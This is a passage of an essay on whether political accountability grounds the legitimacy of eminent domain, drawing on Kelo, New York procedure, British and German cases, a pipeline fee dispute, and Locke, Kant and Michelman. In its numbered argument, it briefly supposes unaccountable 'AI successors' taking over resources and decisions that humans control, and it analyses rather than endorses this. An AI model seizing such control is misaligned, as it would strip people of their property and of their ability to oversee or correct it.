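# Political accountability as a ground for the legitimacy of eminent domain

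## What is eminent domain, and what does the accountability argument say about it?

Eminent domain is the power of a state to take private property without the owner's agreement. Britain calls it compulsory purchase; Canada and much of continental Europe call it expropriation. Governments use it mostly for projects such as roads, schools and power lines, and they pay the owner for the loss. The encyclopedia entry *Eminent Domain* quotes an early written limit on the power from the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which let the state take property only where public necessity plainly demanded it and only after paying. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, from the same period, requires that the taking be for "public use" and that the owner receive "just compensation".

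The holdout problem is the usual reason given for letting a state force sales instead of making offers like any other buyer, as Levine-Schnur and Wagner explain in *Evaluation of Kelo’s Political and Economic Impact*. Suppose a project needs ten plots, each worth 1 to an ordinary buyer but worth 20 together. A builder who already has nine holds land worth 9, so the last plot adds 11, and its owner can ask for nearly that much. Every owner can see this, so each wants to sell last, and the project may never happen even though everyone could have gained. A forced sale at the ordinary price ends the deadlock. This is a reason for somebody to have the power to force sales, but it doesn't settle who should have it.

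### The Kelo case

Most American arguments about eminent domain now refer to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). In 1996 the federal government closed a naval research centre that had employed over 1,500 people in New London, a small Connecticut port. By 1998 the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. That February the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, and local planners hoped other businesses would follow. The New London Development Corporation (NLDC), a private nonprofit with unelected directors, was in charge of planning for them.

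The NLDC's plan covered 90 acres and included a waterfront hotel with shops and restaurants, about 80 new homes, offices, marinas, a riverside walk and room for a Coast Guard museum. The planners projected more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Commentary on Kelo v. City of New London*, the plan would have turned a working-class area into a more affluent one.

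Before the city council approved the plan in January 2000, the NLDC held neighbourhood meetings "to educate the public about the process", consultants compared six alternative proposals, and state agencies reviewed the project. The council also authorised the NLDC to buy the land and, where owners would not sell, to use eminent domain in the city's name.

Most owners sold, but nine people, who owned 15 properties between them, did not. Susette Kelo had lived in her house since 1997, had improved it a good deal and prized its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in hers since her birth in 1918. Nobody alleged that any of the properties was in poor condition. They happened to be inside the plan's boundary. The owners objected in principle to losing their homes to other private users. They did not oppose new development nearby, and they were not holdouts in the economist's sense, because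 they did not want a higher price.

The NLDC started condemnation proceedings, the legal procedure for a forced sale, in November 2000, and the owners sued a month later. A trial judge blocked the taking of the 11 properties on a parcel that the plan had set aside, rather vaguely, for park or marina support, but allowed the other four to be taken. Connecticut's supreme court then allowed all the takings. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, with the majority largely deferring to the city's judgment of what its public needed.

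The plan failed after the homeowners had to leave and the neighbourhood was demolished, and in 2011 officials invited residents to dump storm debris on the site, according to Root's *10 Big Supreme Court Cases To Go* (2026). Root adds that nothing was ever built, but this is no longer true of the wider project area. A city recreation centre has opened beside the land taken from the owners (CT Examiner, *New London Opens Rec Center to a Burst of Emotion*, 2025), and the development agency's page on the site places it inside the Fort Trumbull project (RCDA, *Parcel 3B*, 2025). The Day's *Development booming at Fort Trumbull in New London* lists apartments and a hotel among other plans for the area. This development came roughly twenty years late and bears little resemblance to what the council approved.

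The ruling has lasted longer than the plan. *The Baltimore attorney who won't give up on Poppleton* (Bologna, 2026) reports that an attorney for residents of Poppleton, a West Baltimore neighbourhood, wanted the Supreme Court to overturn *Kelo*. *Supreme Court denies petition from Poppleton residents* (Bologna, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that the Court would not hear the case. The refusal leaves *Kelo* in force but does not decide whether it was right.

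### Four terms

The condemning authority is the body that uses the power. It may be a legislature, a city, an appointed agency such as the NLDC, or a private company licensed by a legislature. Private parties have long used the power. Nineteenth-century Mill Acts let manufacturers who depended on dams flood land upstream if they paid for it, and in 1905 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a landowner widen a ditch across his neighbour's property to bring water to his dry land. In both cases, the private party had the power only because a legislature had granted it.

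The Fifth Amendment limits takings to those for "public use." Read literally, the phrase would cover a road or a military base, which the public owns, and perhaps a railway, which a company owns but must open to everyone. American courts dropped the literal reading long ago and now ask whether the taking serves a public purpose. The *Kelo* majority counted economic development as one.

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. *Eminent Domain* adds that compensation is based on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. Even if the plan had made Fort Trumbull worth ten times as much, Kelo would not have been paid more for her house. The market price also leaves out any value a house has only to someone who has lived in it for eighty years.

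A better-use transfer is a forced transfer justified by the claim that the new holder will make more valuable use of the property. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had such transfers in mind when she warned, in the main *Kelo* dissent, that any property could now go to a new private owner so long as it "might be upgraded". *Kelo* itself is not quite a pure example. The owners asked what would stop a city from giving A's land to B merely because B would use it more productively and pay more tax. The majority answered that the case involved no such one-to-one transfer, and that one made outside an integrated plan would raise a suspicion of private favouritism.

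### Who may decide, and whether the decision is good

People who argue about *Kelo* tend to confuse legitimacy, which is the right to make and enforce a decision, with justification, which depends on whether the decision is a good one. A council can have the right to decide and still make a terrible bargain, as New London's seems to have done in hindsight. Someone with an excellent plan may also have no right to impose it. If a neighbour came to Mrs Dery's door with the market price in cash and drawings for eighty new homes, then carried her furniture into the street, he would be acting without any right to do so, even if the homes were a real improvement.

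A case from Johnston, Rhode Island, shows the same split inside the law. A family wanted to build 254 homes on its 31 acres, and the mayor promised to use all his powers to stop them. The town wrote its own procedure for eminent domain and took the land, saying it was for municipal buildings. In July 2026 a federal judge, Melissa DuBose, ordered the town to give the title back. Reason's *Federal Court Slaps Down Rhode Island Town's Surprise Seizure of Family's Land* (2026) quotes her: "A municipality is not in and of itself a sovereign". A town has only as much of the power as the state legislature has delegated to it. The owners had called the municipal buildings a pretext, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Rules Against Rhode Island Town's Use of Eminent Domain* (2026) points out that the judge left the "public use" question aside. She found that the town had never received authority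 for this kind of taking, so the result did not depend on the project's merits.

A statute can give the power of eminent domain to a body that has no moral claim to it, so legal authority alone does not make a taking legitimate. The accountability argument is meant to explain what gives a body the moral right to take property from an owner who refuses to sell.

### The argument

No single author appears to have published the argument as a whole, and published comparisons of eminent domain with a takeover by AI are hard to find, if there are any. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

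1. A forced better-use transfer needs some ground beyond the better use itself.
2. That ground is the accountability of the taker to the person who loses the property.
3. Accountability exists only within a shared political community.
4. AI successors would not be accountable to humans.
5. So AI successors could never legitimately make such a transfer from humans.

Accountability here means that the taker must give reasons to the people affected, and that those people, or a court acting for them, can reverse the decision or remove whoever made it. A political community is a group whose members must follow its common decisions and have a recognised part in making them. An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that takes over resources and decisions that humans now control.

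The example of the neighbour with the cash makes step 1 intuitive. The law also gives it some support, since the *Kelo* majority repeated the old rule that the state may not take A's property for the sole purpose of giving it to B, even if A gets paid. In New London's case, the majority relied on the better use together with a comprehensive plan, "thorough deliberation" before its adoption, and a state statute that allowed takings for economic development. Some of these additional factors look like accountability, but others don't, since a plan can be comprehensive without anybody having to answer for it. Someone who thinks that only good consequences make a transfer right will reject step 1, because they don't see legitimacy as a separate question from whether the consequences are good.

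Step 2 fits New London fairly well, though less neatly than it first appears. The owners could not vote out the NLDC, but they could sue, and those who lived in the city could vote in elections for the council that had chosen it. There were only nine owners, however, in a city of just under 24,000 people. The neighbourhood meetings gave them information, which is part of what accountability requires, but no power to reverse decisions. Their strongest protection was the trial judge, who ruled for some of them before a higher court overruled him.

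Step 5 also doesn't follow from step 4, because a claim about what AI successors would be like doesn't show what they could never do. Unless successors that answer to humans are impossible, the argument can show at most that unaccountable ones would lack the right.

### How strong is the claim about accountability?

The argument then depends on what "that ground is" means in step 2. People who defend eminent domain by pointing to elections and hearings seldom say which of three claims they mean, and the three lead to different conclusions.

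Accountability might be necessary for a forced better-use transfer to be legitimate. Together with step 3, this claim implies that such transfers are legitimate only within a shared political community, and together with step 4, it rules out unaccountable AI successors. A single counterexample would refute it. The most likely counterexamples involve owners who cannot vote where their land lies. Suppose a Canadian owns a cottage in Maine, and the state takes a strip of her garden to widen a road, hoping to bring in business. She gets a hearing and a fair price. If that seems legitimate, then either accountability is not necessary, or a court hearing is enough to count as accountability. The second answer preserves the claim but casts doubt on step 3, because a court can hear someone from outside the community it serves.

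Alternatively, accountability might be sufficient, so that a taking is legitimate whenever the taker answers to the owner. American law has never gone that far. In 1798 Justice Samuel Chase wrote that it was "against all reason and justice" for a people to entrust a legislature with the power to take property from A and give it to B, and legislatures are among the most accountable institutions. The most relevant evidence concerns owners who are poor or regularly outvoted, whom Justice O'Connor expected to be the losers from *Kelo*. If accountable governments repeatedly take from such people, accountability alone can hardly make a taking legitimate. But even if accountability were sufficient, that would not support the conclusion about AI, because a sufficient condition need not be necessary. Citizenship, for example, is sufficient for a right to enter a country, but foreigners may be allowed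 in too.

A more modest view is that accountability is one ground among several, so something else might make up for its absence, such as full payment or a result good enough to outweigh the wrong. Step 5 then follows only if every other ground fails too. Evidence about payment and results therefore matters a great deal, and some of the evidence on results is discouraging. Levine-Schnur and Wagner compared places in New York City where the city had taken land for economic development with nearby places where it had not, and found no detectable gain in jobs or in the number of businesses. The study covers only one city, and failing to detect a gain does not show that there was none. Still, the finding suggests that a condemning authority's forecast of a better use is a poor substitute for achieving one.

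Another of their findings is relevant to all three claims, which assume that accountability has some effect in practice. After *Kelo*, takings for economic development in New York City became about ninety per cent less likely, although the state had passed no law to restrict them. Their preferred explanation is that officials responded to public anger, but they concede that the city may have run out of suitable projects.

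## What can an owner do to check the body that takes the land?

The effect of accountability depends first on what an owner can do with it, and the US Constitution guarantees very little. In *Bragg v. Weaver* (1919), a Virginia landowner tried to stop county officials from digging earth out of his land to repair the road beside it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. The Court held that if the use is public, a state can let any body it chooses decide whether a taking is necessary. The state need not hold a hearing on that question, because necessity and expediency are "legislative questions, no matter who may be charged with their decision". Owners do have a constitutional right to a hearing about the price, but any say in whether they lose the land has to come from a statute, which the legislature can repeal.

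New York's Eminent Domain Procedure Law goes well beyond this minimum by setting a fixed order of steps from the announcement of a project to the payment. A dispute over a parking lot in Utica went through most of them.

### A parking lot in Utica

Bowers Development, a property company, had a contract to buy a lot of about an acre near a new hospital, where it hoped to build medical offices. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Matter of Bowers Development, LLC v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*, Central Utica Building, which was planning medical offices on the adjoining land, asked the county's development agency to take the lot for a car park that the public could use outside working hours. The agency agreed. Nobody stood to lose a home, and Bowers had lawyers who knew the field, so the case is a fair test of how much the procedure can help someone who uses nearly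 all of it.

The agency needed statutory authority to take the land. New York lets industrial development agencies, which exist to attract business to an area, take land for their own purposes, one of which is to promote commercial facilities. An owner can stop a taking by showing that the project falls outside those purposes. Bowers argued that parking for a medical building was health care, not commerce, and in December 2022 an appellate court agreed and annulled the agency's decision. A year later the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that ruling, holding that a car park for the customers of a profit-making business is plainly commercial.

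Before any judge reviews the taking, the agency must give notice of a public hearing. *N.Y. Eminent Domain Procedure Law Section 202* (2014), which Public.Law reproduces online, requires the agency to advertise the hearing in at least five successive issues of a daily newspaper and to serve a letter on each owner ten to thirty days beforehand. The letter goes to the owner listed in the property tax records, so a tenant may have only the newspaper notice. If the agency leaves someone out by mistake, the taking is still valid. The letter must warn owners that they can later go to court only over facts and objections raised at the hearing.

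According to the New York State Senate's *Public hearings* (2014), the body that wants the land also runs the hearing, to inform the public and review the project's public use and its effect on local people. Officials outline the project, and then anyone present may make a statement or hand in documents. The rules in the New York State Senate's *Conduct of the public hearing* (2014) include no right to question the officials and no vote. An owner can only comment at this stage, but an objection that nobody makes here usually cannot be raised later.

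The agency must publish its findings within ninety days. Under the New York State Senate's *Determination and findings* (2014), they must cover the public use, the location and the reasons for choosing it, and the general effect on the environment and residents. This part of the procedure comes closest to an obligation to give reasons, but the findings don't have to answer what the owner said. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Eminent Domain Procedure Law Section 205* (2014), the agency may also alter the project later, without another hearing, to suit conditions on the site.

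An owner who wants to overturn the findings has thirty days from their publication to petition the Appellate Division, the state's middle tier of courts, under the section the New York State Senate publishes as *Judicial review* (2014). The deadline is strict. In *Matter of Hothhouse v Village of Otisville* (2006), the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, dismissed a petition from owners who were about to lose part of their property and ordered them to pay costs. According to Leagle, a website that publishes court decisions, the last newspaper notice appeared on 16 September 2005 and the owners filed on 18 October, two days late. They could not take the objection to another state court, because Public.Law's *N.Y. Eminent Domain Procedure Law Section 208* (2014) bars every other state court from hearing an objection that belonged in this review.

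Going to court can delay a taking even if the owner loses. The agency issued its findings on the Utica lot in April 2022 but did not ask for the title until March 2024. A taker that waits more than three years to start acquiring the land is legally considered to have abandoned the project. An owner can't use a lawsuit to make the project lapse, though, because the three years then begin only when the court's review ends (Public.Law, *N.Y. Eminent Domain Procedure Law Section 401*).

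The judge had almost nothing left to decide when the transfer of title came before her. New York State can take title by filing a map with the county. Other takers need a court order, but under the New York State Senate's *Filing of acquisition maps; vesting* (2024) the court must grant it if they have followed the procedure. An owner cannot save objections for this stage, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, a legal website. An affiliate of Bowers, which had bought the lot by then, asked for a pause while it sought a further appeal. Clark (2024), in *Matter of Oneida County Indus. Dev. Agency v Utica Med Bldg. LLC*, refused the request and on 20 May 2024 authorised the agency to file its map, which would make it the owner. The state's highest court did not refuse the further appeal until 19 September, in the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Bowers Dev., LLC v Oneida County Indus.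 Dev. Agency* (2024), so an owner can lose the land while still seeking an appeal.

Owners have the most room to contest the amount of compensation, though a higher award does not return the land. A taker in New York must offer at least its own highest approved appraisal, and an owner who thinks this too low can accept it as an advance and claim more. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Eminent Domain Procedure Law Section 512* (2014), a court then hears evidence and sets the amount.

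The next election is a more distant check, because voters do not choose the agency's members. The local governing body appoints between three and seven of them and can dismiss them at any time, according to the statute's text on LegalFix, a legal reference site. Angry voters could therefore replace the county legislators, who could replace the agency's members, who could drop a project before title passed. In Utica, voters had two years to bring this about, at least in principle, though Bowers, as a company, had no vote. Once title has passed, an election can affect only future takings. Knowing whether elections restrain governments in practice requires evidence about elections, not just the procedure.

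### How closely the courts look

An owner can stop a taking at the review stage only if it violates the state or federal constitution, the taker lacks statutory authority, the taker did not follow the required procedure, or the taking will not serve a public use. In the Utica case, the Court of Appeals described this review as "very limited". The need for the project, in that case another car park, is not a ground for review. If the agency shows an adequate basis for its decision, the owner has to prove that the decision was "without foundation".

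In February 2024 the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, answered the public use question in one paragraph of *Matter of Bowers Development, LLC v Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*. Public use, the judges wrote, takes in "virtually any project that may confer upon the public a benefit, utility, or advantage", and the car park would relieve parking and traffic congestion. It did not matter that the congestion came partly from the private offices. In a single sentence, the judges found that none of several other objections justified annulling the decision. According to Clark, these included complaints that the agency favoured a competitor, ignored reasonable alternatives to the lot and negotiated in bad faith. Bowers also complained that the agency's financial help for the project broke a state rule against luring businesses from one area to another, but this fell outside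 the review and would have needed a separate lawsuit.

The judges' choice of reason is perhaps more troubling than the brevity. According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which the Institute for Justice, a property-rights law firm, wrote for Bowers, the agency gave six purposes at the public hearing, including better health care, new jobs, less blight and general prosperity. The firm says the night-time public parking entered the argument only after the hearing. Even if the firm has put this in the worst light, the legal test allows a reason to be added later. A taking passes if it is "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose", whether or not that purpose motivated the agency. An owner who must raise every objection at the hearing may lose in court to a reason that nobody gave there.

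The US Supreme Court has been just as deferential in its three best-known cases:

- In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), it let planners in Washington, DC, whose residents then had no vote for Congress, take a sound department store as part of a slum clearance scheme, and called a legislature's view of the public interest "well-nigh conclusive".
- In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), it let Hawaii transfer land from a few large landlords to their tenants, because breaking up concentrated ownership was a conceivable public purpose.
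- In *Kelo*, it declined to ask whether New London's plan would work or which plots the plan required.

There is a serious case for judicial restraint. Judges have no special skill in predicting whether a hotel will bring jobs, and a judge who overrules a council replaces an elected body's forecast with an unelected person's. But the case is weaker when the body taking the land is also unelected, and weaker still when the court itself supplies the reason for the taking. Some state courts have examined takings more closely. In 2007 Pennsylvania's supreme court blocked a township from taking a family's farm because the evidence did not support the recreational purpose the township claimed.

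Bowers hoped for something similar from the US Supreme Court. The company's lawyers argued that Utica was the kind of one-to-one transfer that the *Kelo* majority had set aside, because the agency knew from the start which company would benefit. The Court hears a case if four of the nine justices want to, and the lawyers counted four who had voted in other cases to look at pretext or at *Kelo* itself. On 24 March 2025 the Court refused, as the lawyers announced in the Institute for Justice's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Infamous Kelo Eminent Domain Decision* (2025). The refusal ended Bowers's case but set no precedent, and New York's courts remain free to apply the same test to other owners.

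### Britain and Germany

Judges elsewhere have been more explicit about why an elected body's involvement matters. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided several disputes together in *Alconbury* (2001). In one, a minister's department was promoting a road scheme that needed compulsory purchase, and the same minister would decide whether the purchases went ahead. The owners argued that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal" when a decision determines their civil rights. A lower court agreed.

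The Law Lords accepted that the minister was not an independent tribunal but unanimously upheld the system. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that in a democracy, elected bodies or people who answer to them should decide what the general interest requires, because that is a matter of policy. The minister, unlike a judge, answers to Parliament. The Law Lords held it sufficient that the High Court could quash a decision that was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair, without reconsidering whether the road was a good idea.

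This is about as close as a court has come to step 2 of the accountability argument. The British owner gets a better hearing than the one in Utica, since an inspector holds an inquiry at which objectors can question the other side's witnesses. But the accountability is to the public at large. Parliament can make a minister explain a road programme, but it seldom has time to discuss one owner's strip of garden, and members whose constituents want the road have no reason to raise the owner's case.

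German judges also tied the power to an elected body, and there the owners won. Daimler-Benz wanted a test track near Boxberg, and the authorities tried to assemble the site from farmland through land consolidation, a procedure that redistributes plots so that many owners share the loss. They argued that the track would bring jobs and strengthen a weak regional economy. Germany's constitution allows expropriation only for the common good and only under a statute. In *Boxberg* (1987), the Constitutional Court found that the statutes used for this taking did not allow expropriation to create jobs or help a region's economy.

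In *Boxberg*, the German court did not rule out taking land for a car maker. But if the public would benefit only indirectly, through a company's success, parliament must say so clearly in a statute, define the purpose, and provide some way of holding the company to it afterwards. The judges wanted parliament to have faced the question beforehand, whereas in *Alconbury* a minister could decide because Parliament was able to question him later. Connecticut's economic development statute in *Kelo* might have met part of the German standard, but probably not the requirement to hold the beneficiary to its purpose.

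Owners seem to do best when they object that the body taking the land never received the power it used. The family in Johnston, Rhode Island, got its title back from the town on this ground, and Bowers's one victory was on the same ground. This protection is limited, because a legislature that wants the project can pass the missing statute. But it forces elected officials to vote for the power openly, which an owner's statement at a hearing cannot do.

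### From an elected council to a private company

Elected bodies often delegate takings. In New London a nonprofit drew up the plan but the council voted on it, while in Utica an appointed agency made the decision itself. *Bragg* treats the two alike because it holds that necessity is a legislative question whoever decides it. The usual reason for judges to defer to a legislature is that voters can remove it, but in the Utica case they gave the same deference to an agency whose members voters could not remove.

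A legislature can set limits when it delegates the power of eminent domain. Public.Law's text of the statute for New York City's development agency includes a declaration that nobody should lose a home to the agency's condemnations for economic or industrial development. A private utility that has the power in New York normally has to post a bond before it gets title, which protects the owner against nonpayment. However, the utility may not have to hold a public hearing, because New York exempts projects that have received a permit from another public agency after a comparable review.

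The federal Natural Gas Act takes delegation further. A company that wants to build an interstate pipeline applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Landowners can file comments and objections. If the commission decides the pipeline is in the public interest, it issues a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". The company then tries to buy the strips of land it needs. If an owner won't agree, the Act lets the company go to court in its own name and take the land by eminent domain.

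The judge in that case will not reconsider whether the pipeline should exist. An owner who objects to the certificate has to ask the commission for a rehearing within thirty days, and can then go to a federal appeals court, which accepts the commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. In the condemnation case, the dispute is usually over the price, and judges have often let companies start work before settling it. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a certificate holder could condemn land belonging to the state of New Jersey over the objection of its elected government.

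A dispute with WBI Energy Transmission, a gas pipeline company, now concerns what such a company owes the people whose land it takes. According to the appeals court's opinion in *WBI Energy Transmission, Inc. v. 189.9 rods in Twsp. 149* (copy from Hall Approved), WBI usually gets its land by voluntary sale but sued when owners in McKenzie County, North Dakota, refused. Prairie Public's *US Supreme Court to hear North Dakota property rights case* (2026) identifies the owners as Leonard and Denae Hoffmann and two neighbours. The Institute for Justice, which also represents these owners, puts WBI's offer at about half of market value in Reason's *A Pipeline Company Seized Their Land* (2026). The owners contested the offer, and in 2021 the two sides settled for a confidential sum.

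That left the lawyers' bill of about $383,375. North Dakota law allows a judge to make the taker pay an owner's legal costs, and the trial judge did so. The Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, reversed the order. It held that the Fifth Amendment, not state law, governs compensation when a company uses this federal power, and that "just compensation" does not include legal fees. Four other federal appeals courts had ruled the other way. The owners say that a private company has to follow the compensation rules of the state where the land lies. WBI answers that the power is federal, so the measure of payment should be too.

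On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (docket *No. 25-159*). The federal government had already sided with WBI (E&E News, *Trump administration backs pipeline company in eminent domain case*). The justices heard argument on 9 November. The next day the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News reported in *Supreme Court* (2026) that justices on the left, on the right and in the middle had found fault with the owners' position, though justices' questions don't always predict their votes. The Court has not yet ruled, and would normally do so by early summer 2027. If WBI wins, owners across the country will lose any state-law right to recover legal fees in these cases. If it loses, pipelines could become much more expensive to build in some states, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

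The fees determine whether an owner can afford the only hearing at which the company itself has to answer. Suppose a strip is worth $60,000 and the company offers $30,000. An owner who spends $40,000 on lawyers and wins the full price ends up with $20,000, less than the company offered. A company that knows this has little reason to make a good offer. North Dakota's elected legislators had dealt with the problem. If federal law governs, their solution no longer applies to federally certified pipelines, and the owners would have to persuade Congress instead.

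When the taker merely holds a licence from an accountable body, defenders of the arrangement can argue that no important accountability is lost. Public officials decided that the pipeline should be built and gave written reasons, and a court could have overturned their decision. On this view, the company is like a contractor who builds a road after the council has voted for it. Congress can also amend or repeal the Act.

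The comparison leaves out the company's own decisions. WBI proposed the pipeline, chose what to offer the ranchers and chose when to sue. Its managers answer to shareholders, who gain when owners accept less. Utica was similar in one respect, since the business that wanted the land asked for it. In both cases the accountable body approved a private party's plan for someone else's property. The owner could hold that body to account for the approval but had little influence over the party that benefited.

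Most people accept that railways, power companies and pipelines may sometimes acquire land by eminent domain. If they are right, step 2 of the accountability argument needs rewording, because a licensed company mostly isn't accountable to the owner. Such takings could meet a looser condition, that somebody who can grant, limit and withdraw the power must answer for how the taker uses it. The Natural Gas Act doesn't guarantee even this, because a certificate approves a route but leaves disputes over the company's dealings with the owner to the courts, and the owner may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

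## Why would accountability make a forced transfer legitimate?

A hearing, a lawsuit or an election can hold a taker accountable for its decision, but none of them turns an owner's refusal into consent. Susette Kelo refused throughout, so if New London had a right to take her house, that right must have come from the city's accountability. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main explanations of how accountability could create such a right.

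The explanations have different implications for a wise and fair governor whom nobody elected and nobody can sue or remove. She takes exactly the land that the best elected government would have taken, for the same projects and at the same prices. If her takings are still wrong, accountability matters in itself. Otherwise, it matters only for its results, because most unaccountable rulers behave worse than she does.

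### Consent through representatives

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke argues that no government may take any part of a man's property without his own consent, which seems to forbid eminent domain altogether. He reasons that people set up governments to protect what they own, so it would be absurd if they lost it by doing so. He adds that people do not really own what someone else may rightfully take whenever he pleases.

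Locke compared government with an army. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can hang the soldier for refusing, but neither can take a penny from him. The army protects everyone else by fighting, which requires the soldier's obedience but not his savings. For Locke, even a power of life and death is limited to the purpose for which people gave it.

Locke accepted taxes, however, even though they take people's money. He thought it fair that everyone who enjoys a government's protection should pay a share of its cost. He still required the taxpayer's consent, but he described it as "his own Consent, i.e. the Consent of the Majority", given directly or through chosen representatives. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 7*, from a Harvard course on political philosophy, asks students: if a government may not violate property rights and yet may tax, what would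 count as a violation?

Locke equates an owner's consent with the majority's, which is a problem for eminent domain because a majority's consent isn't the consent of an owner who refuses. The usual way to reconcile the two is an original agreement, which Locke describes earlier in the *Second Treatise*. People who form a political society agree to go along with its majority, so someone who loses a vote has already accepted the procedure that decided it.

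Some owners do agree in advance that a vote can force them to sell. Suppose a woman buys a flat in a building whose rules let four-fifths of the owners sell the whole building. If they later outvote her, she has little ground for complaint, because she could have read the rules and bought somewhere else. Wilhelmina Dery, however, was born under New London's rules, and any town she could have moved to would have been under a government with the same power. Her staying is therefore weak evidence that she agreed to that power.

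Even if the original agreement were real, its scope would be unclear. If it covers every taking that a majority favors, then owners keep their property only while the majority lets them, and by Locke's own standard they have no property at all. A charitable reader might answer that Locke objected only to arbitrary takings, and that a legislature that must show a public purpose and pay the owner doesn't take whenever it pleases. This is probably the best way to reconcile eminent domain with what he wrote, but it gives up most of the original argument, because the owner now has property only because the power to take it has limits, and her consent plays no part.

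The consent argument also fits taxes better than takings, because a majority that votes for a tax has to pay it but loses very little by voting to take fifteen properties it doesn't own.

Locke also argued, more practically, that there is little reason to fear plunder from assembly members who serve for a time and then become ordinary subjects, because they have to live under the laws they made. Members of a permanent assembly, or one man with absolute power, may come to think their interests are separate from the people's and take the people's property. On this argument, accountability matters for its results. But the safeguard works better for general laws than for taking particular plots of land, because a councillor who leaves office will pay the tax she voted for but will not lose her own house when she has voted to take someone else's.

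According to the consent argument, accountability matters in itself, and even a wise governor has no right to take property if nobody authorised her. But an owner who never agreed to the original bargain can also object that they never authorised an elected council.

### A will that everyone shares

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797, also translated as *Science of Right*), Immanuel Kant offered an argument that doesn't depend on actual consent. He began with how one person's ownership can bind other people, a more basic question than eminent domain.

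Suppose a woman fences off an empty field and declares it hers. By herself, she has created a new duty for everyone else to keep out, even when she is away. Kant denied that any person could have this authority over others, because one person's will "cannot serve as a compulsory law for all" without violating their freedom. Only a will that binds everyone, including her, can impose such a duty. People have such a will only in what Kant called a civil state, where they live under common laws that a public authority makes and enforces. Before that, her hold on the field is provisional. She may defend it, but only in the expectation that a common law will one day confirm it.

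Kant listed three ways of acquiring things: by one's own act, by a contract between two people, and by a law of the whole community. When the owner refuses, there is no contract, so a forced transfer has to rest either on the taker's own act or on law.

The neighbour who comes to Mrs Dery's door with cash and drawings is trying to impose a new duty to leave on her by his own act alone. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of a book on Kant's political philosophy, argues more generally that even if an arrangement benefits everyone in the long run, this doesn't show that any particular person has to obey it, because other people may not force someone into an arrangement merely because it would benefit her. On this view, offering more money or better drawings wouldn't give the neighbour the right to make Mrs Dery leave.

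Better motives wouldn't help him either. Locke and Thomas Hobbes, an earlier English philosopher, thought people needed government because they are biased and know too little, but Ripstein explains that the problems Kant found would remain however good people were. Without public institutions, nobody can create binding property rights alone, enforce rights on everybody's behalf, or settle a dispute they are party to. People therefore need a legislature, an executive and a court. Like the neighbour, the wise governor therefore has no right to take land on her own judgment. The town of Johnston was arguably in the same position, since no legislature had given it the power it used.

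Outnumbering someone doesn't give people authority over him. Kant wrote that if everyone else wanted a man to give up what he held, but had no common constitution with him, they would still have only a "one-sided or unilateral will". Locke would have counted the majority's consent as the man's own. For Kant, a majority can bind him only if its vote is a way for the whole community, including him, to make law.

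How could an ordinary council vote be an act in everybody's name? Ripstein asks a similar question at the start of the chapter: how can an institution staffed by "ordinary fallible human beings" have powers that none of them has alone? The Kantian answer is that officials act for the public when they stay within an office that public law defines, just as a judge's ruling binds people in a way that her private opinions do not. But city council members also have friends, donors and hopes of re-election. They ought to act in Mrs Dery's name as well as everybody else's, but Kant's argument gives no test for telling when they do.

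Kant also described the common will as something that exists "in idea", so his argument does not obviously require an actual vote. It supports general laws and independent judges much more strongly than elections. A hereditary king who ruled by law and submitted disputes to real courts might meet its requirements, although he is hardly accountable to his subjects in the ordinary sense. In Utica, Kant's argument supports the complaint that the agency was largely the judge of its own case.

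It also does not follow that a public authority may take land for a better use just because nobody else may. Kant held that a civil constitution secures what people already have rather than handing out property from scratch. Ripstein likewise resists treating property as a mere by-product of public policy. A Kantian could agree that only a legislature can authorise a taking and still deny that a more profitable hotel is a good enough reason for one. The argument makes public authority necessary but not sufficient for a legitimate forced transfer. It is important to the accountability argument because it is the only one of the four that directly supports a claim of necessity.

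Someone who judges transfers only by their consequences can reject Kant's starting point, and Kant may not have offered a proof that would persuade them. Capps and Rivers (2024) emphasise in *The Postulate of Public Right* that he treated the need for a civil condition as a postulate, roughly a principle that people must presuppose when they reason about how to act. Kant also did not treat the boundaries of the community as fixed. He thought that people who cannot avoid affecting one another's possessions may compel one another to enter a common constitution, and that the lack of a shared political community is a reason to form one.

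### Losing now and gaining later

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), Frank Michelman, a Harvard law professor, asked a narrower question than Locke or Kant. He took it for granted that government may override owners, and asked when it may leave a person with a loss and pay nothing for it. A highway department that reroutes traffic, for example, can ruin a shop without owing its owner anything. His answer still bears on forced sales, because the market price also leaves part of an owner's loss unpaid.

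He began with a strict test, under which a project makes people better off overall only if those who gain could promise those who lose enough for everybody to agree to it. No planner can know other people's minds, so only unanimous agreement would be sure proof. Failing that, the government should hear the losers' claims and make a genuine effort to pay them. Otherwise nobody could be sure that the project was not "pure spoliation by the majority".

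Finding, valuing and paying for every loss from every public project would be far too expensive. Michelman thought that people therefore accept some unpaid losses, expecting the benefits and burdens of many projects to even out over time and leave everyone ahead.

Suppose, for example, that a town of 1,000 households carries out ten projects. Each project gives every household a benefit worth 1 and leaves one displaced household with a loss of 100 after compensation. The town gains 1,000 and loses 100 each time, for a net gain of 900 per project and 9,000 over all ten.

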